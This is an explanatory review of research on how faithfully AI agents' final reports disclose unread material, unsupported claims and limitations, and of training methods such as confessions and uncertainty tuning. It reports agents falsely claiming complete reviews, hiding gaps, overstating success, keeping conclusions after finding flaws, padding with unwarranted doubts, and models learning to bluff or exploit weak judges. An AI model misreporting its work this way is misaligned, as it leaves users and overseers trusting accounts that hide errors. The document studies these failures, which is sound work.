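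## Do agents' final reports disclose what was left undone or unsupported?

An agent's final report is often the only account of its work that anyone reads. But the software that runs the agent also logs every file it opened, every command it ran and every result it received. If an agent prepares the woman's tax return and reports that it read her whole folder, the log shows whether it opened the food bank's receipt. An experimenter can therefore look for undisclosed gaps without examining the model's internals.

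### Claims to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with logs on five tasks, together called OverclaimBench. Each task required an agent to review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. One task was to vet 240 mathematical proofs, and another was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review. The tools all worked, and the files for each task fitted within the context window of each of the eight proprietary models.

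The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tool output included at least one line from it that appeared in no other file, even if the agent read no further. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

A judge model then compared each incomplete review's report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of these runs, the agent falsely claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The judge's labels were fairly stable. It labeled every incomplete run eight times and gave the same label each time for 91.1% of them.

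The table shows six of the twelve models. The last three columns divide up each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't disclose it | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
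| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Claude Opus 5 was the least misleading of the twelve, at 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna was the most misleading, at 96.2%.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. So these false claims can't all come from agents losing track of a few files at the end of a long job.

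The undisclosed gaps are harder to judge. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of those modules, and compiling a module doesn't show the agent its contents. Its report also listed the parts of the code it had inspected, so a careful reader might have suspected that it had skipped others.

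An agent can have good reasons to search selectively instead of reading everything, and the label "misleading" doesn't apply to selective searching that it discloses. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 disclosed the kind of gap that a faithful gap list should contain. It said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Such admissions were so rare that their absence was only weak evidence that a review was complete. If we count every complete review as a report without an admission, 622 of the 988 reports without one (63%) came from incomplete reviews, compared with 67.9% of all reports.

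These rates come from demanding tasks, so they are a poor estimate of how often agents mislead people on short, everyday jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

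### Defects in the unread files

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Before the main test, the researchers gave a model only the files needed to find each defect and checked that it reported the problem, then repaired the defect and checked that it stopped reporting it. This is close to the intervention test, and it shows that supplying the right files can be enough to correct the omission.

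In the main test, agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Failing to read a file was therefore often a cause of error, and a report that didn't mention the unread file had poor recall of those causes.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. Agents that didn't disclose their gaps missed 42.0%. The agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because they made false claims. The false claims were harmful because they left users with no reason to look for the missed defects.

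Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find. Their users at least had a warning, but an agent can accurately report what it read and still leave out things it got wrong. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 correctly said which groups of files it had only skimmed, and all 15 unopened files were in those groups. But it didn't report a switched-off alarm in a file it had read.

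### Handing the reading to other agents

Many agents can pass parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back. In 1,200 further runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to use subagents or forbade them to.

| | No subagents | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
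| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All reviews that were misleading | 46% | 31% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Requiring subagents made users less likely to receive a misleading report, because more of the reviews were complete. But when a gap remained, the report was less likely to disclose it. Among incomplete reviews, false claims of a full review fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while undisclosed gaps roughly doubled. The overall rise in the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports came from the Claude models, as the GPT models were already misleading in over 93% of theirs.

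One possible reason is that the main agent relies on its subagents' reports. If a subagent skips ten files and doesn't report it, the main agent may lack the information it needs to disclose the gap. A complete log would still show the gap if it included the subagents' work, as it did in this experiment.

### What developers' system cards measure

Developers have begun to test for this problem and discuss it in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". According to its card, Claude Opus 5 can also pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were misleading in 93.6%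 of their incomplete reviews.

A measure of false claims can miss undisclosed gaps. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims among the twelve models, at 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but it failed to disclose the gap in another 65.9%. A missing warning can do as much harm as a false assurance to someone who relies on a report to decide what to check.

### Reports from ordinary coding work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports that agents had written for real software developers. They checked 435 reports against the preceding conversations and logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). A similar share of all OverclaimBench runs (35.9%) contained a false claim of a full review, though the tasks and kinds of claim differed.

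Yang and colleagues collected 339 such claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One user, for example, had errors caused by missing database tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist, but the same errors came back. When the user objected, the agent found that its routine discarded every database command because each one followed a comment. The agent had changed the code but had no evidence that the change worked, so a faithful report would have said "I haven't checked that the tables now exist".

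The logs usually contain enough evidence to identify unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares a report with the log and checks for the kinds of problem they had catalogued. It scored 93.1% on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for sound and unsound reports. The same model scored about 80% when it was just asked to find unsupported claims. These scores concern what a report claims, so a report that left out an important failure could still pass if it made no unsupported claims.

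Omissions are harder to score because a good summary leaves out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that reports referred to about one action in eleven. A developer usually doesn't need to know about the other ten. However, the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a developer couldn't use it to tell which sessions had gone wrong. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) proposes a more targeted measure, which compares how well questions about the state of a task can be answered from the report versus the record of the work.

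A report can also disclose a problem in words the user can't understand. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to work on research and business projects for a scripted user. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 disclosed that the system had silently ignored the setting "reader_size: 70B". This may have been an important limitation, but nothing the user had seen explained the setting. Another model read each reply from the user's position and judged 54% of 480 replies unusable, mostly because of unexplained names and references. The rate was 70% for replies that followed three or more rounds of tool use.

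### Limitations sections in research papers

Checking whether a research conclusion has enough support is harder than checking whether an agent opened a file. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on AutoResearchEval, a benchmark of 100 research tasks based on published papers, for a total of 800 runs. In 70 tasks, the agent received an open scientific question but not the published findings. In the other 30, it had to match or improve on a measurable result.

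The agents ran their own studies and wrote them up as papers. Their instructions required a limitations section covering what they hadn't tested and anything that had broken or needed a workaround. They also had to reread the paper as a sceptical reviewer and name the weakest point in its argument. Each paper was therefore supposed to contain something like a gap list.

A judge agent running Claude Opus 5 examined the logs, code, data and papers, and could rerun simple calculations. Its findings were sorted into 45 types of failure. Three experts labelled 50 of the runs to validate the labels. The judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript in a single pass. About 85% of the failures the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the failures the experts identified.

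By this count, agents omitted critical limitations in 62.2% of runs. In 82.5%, they found a serious flaw during their review and still delivered the same conclusion. Because these percentages add up to 144.7%, both must have happened in at least 358 of the 800 runs, or about 45%.

In one run, an agent using GLM-5.2 studied why small firms fail to adopt digital technology, and its model ranked skills as the top obstacle. The agent's paper listed five limitations, but Fei and colleagues found that it left out the two that invalidated the result.

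One critical problem was that the agent had chosen the model's weights by hand, so the ranking followed from which weight it had made the largest. Its robustness check varied those weights by up to 40%, which couldn't show whether the original values were right. The other was that the study answered a different question from the original paper, which measured prediction error. The five items in the limitations section may have been reasonable, but on this account they included neither problem.

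Whether the agent answered the wrong question is debatable, because it hadn't seen the published findings and may not have known which measure the original paper used. The hand-picked weights are a clearer omission, but they are a design flaw, and the instructions for the limitations section were to report things left untested or broken. As with requests for "missing information", the wording of a request can lead a model to overlook the cause that matters.

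The 82.5% figure needs more caution than the 62.2% because Fei and colleagues are less confident in labels that depend on judging an agent's reasoning, including the label for finding a flaw and not correcting it. They don't report how well the judge agreed with the experts on each type of failure, so the error in either figure is unknown. The judge also had instructions to cover 25 to 40 problems per run and to watch for flaws that an agent had named but not fixed, which may have raised the count.

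The agents were told to write a review and to hedge their conclusion where the evidence was weak, but the review step didn't require them to fix the flaws they named. Some flaws may therefore have gone uncorrected because the agents did only what they were told. That wouldn't excuse a confident conclusion, but it could make the problem easier to fix.

An agent can have a lower rate of uncorrected flaws because it identifies fewer flaws in the first place. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 60%, but it omitted critical limitations most often, in 79% of its runs.

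### Doubts without support

A report can also have the opposite fault of raising doubts that the evidence doesn't justify. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had twelve models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers published before ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. In a separate test, the models wrote new paragraphs from a sheet listing a paper's methods and results.

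Another model counted the sentences that questioned or narrowed a claim when nothing in the material the writer had received supported doing so. The table gives the rate of these unsupported qualifications per 100 words and the share of the authors' claims that each model retracted when revising.

| Writer | Revising results | Revising discussion | Discussion written from evidence | Claims retracted |
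|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.38 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 0.98 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 1.0% |

The authors' figure for discussion from evidence is high because they knew more about their work than the sheet contained. The models had only the sheet, which listed every result, including unfavourable ones, but GPT-6 Astra still put at least one unsupported qualification in every discussion paragraph it wrote from evidence.

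No model added qualifications when asked only to polish the text. Models added some when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, and did so most often when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. A request for limitations resembles the last two prompts, so it may lead a model to raise doubts whether or not the work justifies them.

Two doctoral students compared the full papers with some of the revisions written in response to a reviewer's likely concerns. Of 60 qualifications from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. If warranted qualifications count as correct items, precision was between 27% and 35%, depending on how the five cases where the students disagreed are counted. GPT-6 Astra's retractions were warranted much more often. Both students classed 18 of its changes as retractions, and both judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary.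 The model was therefore correcting real overstatements, but it also added a lot of caution that readers didn't need.

AI reviewers gave higher scores for the extra caution. When Liao and colleagues asked another model to delete only the qualifications, the reviewers' overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points on a ten-point scale, though part of the drop may be due to other content lost in the deletion. In a small study, four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's cautious versions harder to read than its polished ones.

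These experiments show that a long limitations section can be mostly padding. They used other people's research, so they don't show how often agents add needless doubts to reports on their own work.

### Not noticing, not saying and not acting

An agent can't disclose a problem it hasn't noticed. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the flawed step correctly and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. It seems to have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected.

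Fei and colleagues describe a similar failure in a research paper written by an agent running MiniMax M3. A formula error had inflated the study's estimated statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, to 23%, when the usual method gives about 8 to 14%. In its review, the agent called this analysis the paper's strongest contribution. It named an interpretation that the paper had already hedged as the weakest point. Asking for a longer review might only have produced more safe criticisms like that one. A check that doesn't repeat the agent's reasoning, such as recalculating the power with standard software, could help.

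It is harder to establish that an agent noticed a problem but didn't report it, because logs can show that the information was available to the agent but not that the agent considered it when writing. The best evidence comes from changing the request while keeping the work the same. Jiang and colleagues went back to 256 points where an agent was about to reply and added a message specifying what the reply must contain, including what the agent had done, the result and where the user could check the evidence. Important omissions fell from 0.68 to 0.54 per reply, and factual errors fell from 0.73 to 0.53. Telling the agents only that the user hadn't seen their work made little difference to the combined total of omissions and errors.

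The agents could have reported about a fifth of what they left out if asked more specifically. The other omissions remained, and the agents in OverclaimBench often hid their gaps even though the prompt asked about scope. For unread files, a program can avoid the problem by listing them directly from the log.

Sometimes the agent states the problem and then ignores it. In one AutoResearchEval run, an agent compared a simple method for forecasting the energy used by heating and cooling with a neural network. The simple method's error was 22.4% lower, but the network had barely learned anything. In its review, the agent called the comparison "uninterpretable" because the network was almost certainly broken. It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison with one line of code. It did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

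A better gap list wouldn't have helped here, because the paper already included the relevant gap. Fei and colleagues suggest that the system running the agent could refuse such a report until the agent changes the result or the claim. This would work only if most of the stated flaws were real. If an agent added as many redundant doubts as GPT-6 Astra did in its revisions, the system would delay sound reports too, and someone would still have to decide which doubts deserved a response.

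## Can training make the lists more faithful?

A developer who wants better gap lists has to reward them during training, and ordinary training rewards something else. For a question with a known answer, the usual score is 1 if the model gets it right and 0 otherwise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring encourages guessing. If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, then

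expected score for answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,
expected score for "I don't know" = 0.

Answering scores higher on average than saying "I don't know", even when the answer has only a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up information. A model that admits ignorance will therefore rank below an otherwise identical one that guesses.

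They suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering and should abstain.

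*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* rewards abstention directly, with 1 point for success, *c* points for falling back and 0 for an error. Standard training methods often handled this reward badly, and one small model learned to abstain on every training problem. Once a model almost always abstains, it produces too few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore maximised

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error)),

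which keeps pushing the model towards solving problems even when success has become rare. On AIME, a hard maths competition, their trained model made errors on 79.1% of problems when told to be optimistic and 8.9% when told to be careful. Its success rate was only 3.1 points lower with the careful instruction, though it must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems.

The model often explained why it abstained. On one geometry problem, it wrote that it might need techniques it wasn't recalling. But it earned *c* points for abstaining whatever reason it gave, so the reward didn't directly encourage true reasons. Nor would it directly encourage an accurate gap list under an answer if the scoring program checked only the answer.

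### Matching the hedge to the answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train a model to hedge according to how much its own answers vary. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, needs questions but no correct answers. It creates training examples in five steps:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split the answer into separate claims.
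3. Measure the model's confidence in each claim as the share of its other sampled answers that don't contradict it.
4. Choose a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "certain" for anything above 0.90.
5. Rewrite the answer to include the hedge.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions, added the hedges and fine-tuned the model on the results. They skipped the second step because nearly all the answers made only one claim.

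To score a claim, they compare the model's confidence *C* with how decisive the wording sounds, *D*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − |*D* − *C*|.

They then average the scores so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets about 0.5. OLMo2 13B, a small open model, scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt, 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty and 0.78 after training. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on the three question sets tested.

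Some of the hedges could mislead readers. OLMo2 answered only about a quarter of one set of questions correctly, and after training it described 54% of its answers to that set as "impossible" or "almost impossible". One sampled answer reads, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." The hedge means that the model would rarely give this answer again, but a reader might take it as evidence that Michell didn't direct the film.

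*MetaFaith* also tries to match wording to confidence, but by changing the prompt instead of the model. Another model writes instructions that describe the answering model as highly aware of its own confidence and give examples of hedged wording. On the same set of questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 when simply asked to express uncertainty and 0.75 with these instructions. Instructions with only the examples reached 0.69, so most of the gain didn't depend on describing the model as self-aware. Eikema and colleagues argue that fine-tuning produces larger gains than prompting, but the scores of 0.78 and 0.75 can't show whether it does because they come from different models and different judges.

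Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose this match, which they call faithful uncertainty, as a goal for the field. They argue that models can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to withhold only the wrong ones. In a simulation, a model with a 25% error rate and a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. Hedging lets the model give those answers with a warning. Yona and colleagues accept that hedging can't help with errors a model makes confidently. They call these "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can correct.

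### A degree of doubt without a reason

The two methods and the proposal all leave out the reason for the doubt. In the invented tax case, the model got the woman's tax right in 20% of runs. Suppose it gave the same wrong figure in the other 80%. Using Eikema and colleagues' table of hedges, a perfectly trained model would call the wrong figure "quite likely" and the right one "almost impossible". These hedges would match its confidence without mentioning donations.

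This kind of training can also remove the reason a model gives for its uncertainty. When asked who directed the film *Anything Else* and told to express uncertainty, the original OLMo2 named Woody Allen but expressed doubt about whether he had shared the credit. The trained model wrote only that it was "very likely" Allen. The original's reason may have had little to do with its uncertainty, though it sounds plausible. Of five answers sampled from the trained model, four named Allen, one gave a different name and none mentioned a co-director.

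Yona and colleagues describe identifying the source of a model's uncertainty as an open problem. They also warn that a model could learn to sound honestly uncertain without expressing its actual uncertainty, for instance by hedging whenever a prompt contains a rare name.

They also worry that training examples stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes. An example that teaches the model to write "I don't know the 2026 donation rule" becomes false as soon as the model learns the rule. A developer training a model to write gap lists would therefore have to keep checking which gaps the model still has.

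### Predicting accuracy

A developer can train a model to predict whether it will be right, instead of matching its confidence to the consistency of its answers. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models this way. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model estimated its accuracy, defined as the probability it would give to the correct option.

Before training, the confidence the models stated in words was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the researchers read these later estimates from a probe on the models' activations, not from their words, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of training.

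To find out what the models had learned, the researchers also measured consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − *H*/log *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities and *M* is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 either way, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if one of the others is.

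The trained models' confidence tracked accuracy only on questions close to their training data. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some kinds of arithmetic and tested on a similar new kind, easy multiplication. Its confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In another, it was trained on 18 medical subjects and tested on three new ones, including ophthalmology. Its confidence then correlated 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also went back to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine questions.

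This leaves confident errors unflagged. On many of the medical questions, Qwen consistently chose the same wrong option, so its accuracy on them was near zero. But its estimates of that accuracy never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, and were often much higher.

Yax and colleagues explain that a model can detect how concentrated its answers are on any subject, but they are equally concentrated whether a firm belief is true or false. To do better, the model has to learn from experience which kinds of question it gets wrong, as an outside observer could. A developer could train a model on questions about the 2026 tax changes until it learned to distrust its answers about donations. But the developer would need the correct answers to do this, and could use them to teach the model the donation rule instead. The next year's changes would again be unfamiliar.

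The study covers only small models that chose from a list of options without reasoning first. A model that reasons before answering might detect, for example, that its figures for tax limits come from an earlier year.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training that comes closer to gap lists. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a confession, after it had answered. The report has three parts:

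- a list of the instructions and goals, explicit or implied, that the answer should have met;
- an analysis of whether it met each one;
- a list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

The third part of the confession is a gap list, and training rewarded it. A separate reward model scored each confession on whether it listed all the goals, judged compliance accurately and covered the uncertainties. This score never affected the reward for the answer, so reporting a fault did not reduce that reward. If the model had cheated on a test, reporting it raised the confession's score.

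OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, not of violations. If half the answers had broken instructions, for example, the model would have failed to confess to 8.8% of violations.

The 4.4% applies to the compliance analysis and doesn't measure how well the model listed its uncertainties. A model could admit every broken instruction and still write a list of uncertainties unrelated to its errors. It could also follow every instruction on the woman's tax return and get the figure wrong.

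OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. These are among the gaps users most need to know about. Confession training seems to help a model disclose what it can already recognise in its own conduct, such as a shortcut it took, but there is little sign so far that it helps the model recognise more. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

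### A judge who can't see the cause

The main objection to this kind of training, which also applies to human raters, is that a judge who can't see what caused an error can only reward a list for being plausible. OpenAI doesn't give the judge labels showing which instructions the model broke. It explains that developers often lack such labels and could penalise the violation directly if they had them. If the judge of the woman's tax return also uses last year's donation rule, it might give full marks to a list that names her age, other income and retirement account but not the donation rule.

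In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when a model is rewarded for claims that nobody has checked. In one task, a model had to decide whether a short program was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to give an input that made the program fail, and a checker could confirm the failure. If it answered "correct", it received *b* points without any check.

On a buggy program, "correct" therefore always pays *b*. An honest "buggy" pays *r* points if the model's input exposes the bug, which happens with probability *p*, so it pays *pr* on average. Honesty should survive training if

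*pr* > *b*.

One model found a valid input 73.5% of the time before training, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1/0.735 = 1.36 times the reward for "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and maths problems where the model could answer "I don't know". Many runs below the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, but no run above it did.

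On some of the logic puzzles, a probe fitted before training could still recover the right answer from the activations of a model that had learned to bluff. Training had changed what the model reported without removing this information. Rewarding plausible gap lists could likewise teach a model that has some internal sign of the real problem to write about something else.

OpenAI replies that a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier to give than an invented one that will convince the judge. It supports this with an experiment in which a weak model scored both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak scoring, so its answers looked better while becoming less accurate. Its confessions became more accurate because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to score well on them.

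The reply makes sense for misconduct that the model can recognise. A model that has exploited a test only has to describe what it did, whereas a convincing lie would have to fit the rest of the evidence. But a model that believes last year's donation rule still applies can't give a true explanation of its error. It doesn't need to lie either, because it can sincerely list common tax questions. That list is easy to write and may satisfy the judge, so the experiment doesn't answer the objection for false beliefs.

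### Rewarding items that fix the answer

A reward based on the intervention test would avoid relying on a judge's impression. After the model writes a list *L*, the trainer supplies the information it asks for, has the model answer again several times and calculates

reward(*L*) = P(correct | everything on *L* supplied) − P(correct | irrelevant text of equal length) − *k*|*L*|,

where |*L*| is the number of items and *k* is a small charge for each one.

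In the invented tax case, the donation rule raised accuracy by 61 points more than irrelevant text did. With a penalty of 2 points per item, a list containing only that rule would score 61 − 2 = 59. The model's actual list would score about 0 − 6 = −6 if its three items made no difference to accuracy. If the model added the rule to those three, the list would score about 61 − 8 = 53. The penalty discourages padding, but including the cause affects the score far more than keeping the list short.

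Supplying the whole list at once also credits items that help only in combination. In the version with forgotten bank interest, the donation rule alone would score 1 − 2 = −1, while the rule and the interest together would score 82 − 4 = 78.

Some existing training comes close to this. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards a model for asking questions whose answers reveal information that the researchers had hidden. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewards a model for noticing that a problem lacks a premise and for identifying which one. CLARITI's training, described earlier, favoured questions about the kinds of information that usually matter most. Ren and colleagues trained models to use the two uncertainty labels, and Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. Both groups also scored outputs against known answers, but the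 models didn't have to name what they lacked.

With these methods, researchers can check whether an output is right because they planted the gaps or measured the behaviour themselves. None of the methods rewards a model for listing the causes of its natural errors. Rules that changed after a model's training data ended could provide a more natural test, because the model may hold a false belief that the trainer knows how to correct.

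A model could exploit even this reward. It might list "the correct tax figure" or "the whole tax code" as a gap, much as o3 proposed the largest possible house when prompted for an edit that would change its judgement. The trainer would have to reject items that are themselves the answer, and penalize the length of the text supplied as well as the number of items.

The model could also learn to answer badly without help, so that its list appeared to make a bigger difference. OpenAI's separation of rewards would partly prevent this, because the list's score wouldn't count towards the answer's reward. Training on the lists could still change the answers indirectly, so having a frozen copy of the model write the answers would be safer. The trainer would need to update the copy occasionally, or the lists would describe gaps that the current model no longer had.

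The penalty per item also has to be set carefully. In Bottman and Oblomkov's study, rewarding confirmed bugs too heavily made the models report bugs that weren't there. When *pr* was three times *b*, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. If the penalty for an unnecessary item is tiny compared with the reward for a real cause, a model may similarly learn to list everything it can think of.

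Finally, someone has to check the new answers, which is easy for a tax figure but much harder for a long piece of writing. For this reason, *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* does not reward questions by the quality of the final response. The responses typically ran to more than 500 tokens, and the reference answers didn't cover everything a good response might contain. Useful questions were also rare early in training, so the model would have received little reward to learn from.

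## What can an overseer do with such a list?

Suppose a model writes a report with 200 factual claims, 10 of which are wrong, and lists 20 claims it is unsure of. Four of those 20 are wrong. An overseer who checks the listed claims finds four errors, whereas checking 20 claims at random would find one on average. But six of the 180 unlisted claims are also wrong, an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 5% for the whole report.

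An overseer could use the list to decide where to look first, or to decide that the rest needs no look. The numbers support the first use well and the second hardly at all. Let *e* be the share of all claims that are wrong, *f* the share that the model lists, and *R* the list's recall, here the share of wrong claims that are on it. Then

error rate among listed claims = *eR*/*f* = 0.05 × 0.4/0.1 = 20%,
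error rate among the others = *e*(1 − *R*)/(1 − *f*) = 0.05 × 0.6/0.9 = 3.3%.

To bring the second rate down to 1% with a list of the same length, recall would have to rise from 40% to 82%.

If a check takes five minutes, checking an unlisted claim is worthwhile when a missed error would waste more than 5/0.033 = 150 minutes. Without the list, checking any claim is worthwhile above 5/0.05 = 100 minutes. The list therefore justifies skipping the 180 unlisted claims only if a missed error would waste between 100 and 150 minutes. Below 100 minutes, they wouldn't be worth checking even without the list. Checking a random 40 of the 180 isn't a reliable way to find out whether they contain any errors, because it will miss all six errors about 22% of the time.

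### Doubtful answers in practice

The same pattern appears in real data. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI fact-checker that rated each of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. It judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, but only 60.5% of the 280 it was least confident about.

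These figures imply about 236 errors, of which 111 were among the 280 ratings. A random sample of 280 would have contained about 34 errors. But the other 125 or so errors were among the ratings with higher confidence, 7.6% of which were wrong.

Knowing which ratings are doubtful helps only if someone can improve on them. A majority vote of crowd workers was correct for 71.3% of the 280 sentences, and using their votes for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later round, when workers also saw search results and quotations that the AI had collected, they were correct for 84.5% of the sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some workers had more practice by then, which may explain part of the gain.

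*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), a follow-up with more varied tasks, found much less benefit. It used GPT-5 mini's stated confidence to decide which answers to replace with people's answers. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On a set of questions where the model was least confident, it got 37.7% right and unaided people got 28.4%, so passing all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50), so it was no use for deciding which answers to check.

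### What stated doubt does to a reader

A list can also change how much its reader checks. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each word, or for each argument for and against the answer.

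The scores for separate arguments are the closest thing to a gap list. People who saw them clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores. They also searched the web for fewer questions, 25% compared with 34%. The two groups' accuracy was practically the same, at 64.6% and 65.7%.

Some of the skipped checks may have been unnecessary, since people searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The other groups also didn't see the diagram of the arguments that came with the scores, so the diagram may have reduced the checking. Even so, the most list-like display led people to check less and didn't help them answer better.

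Written reasons for doubt had a similar effect in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), in which 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Of those who read why the AI was uncertain, for example because two documents conflicted, 55% opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who saw only a percentage. With explanations of the verdict, the figure was 57%, so people seem to read less evidence after any explanation, whether or not it is about doubt. The reasons for doubt didn't significantly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts.

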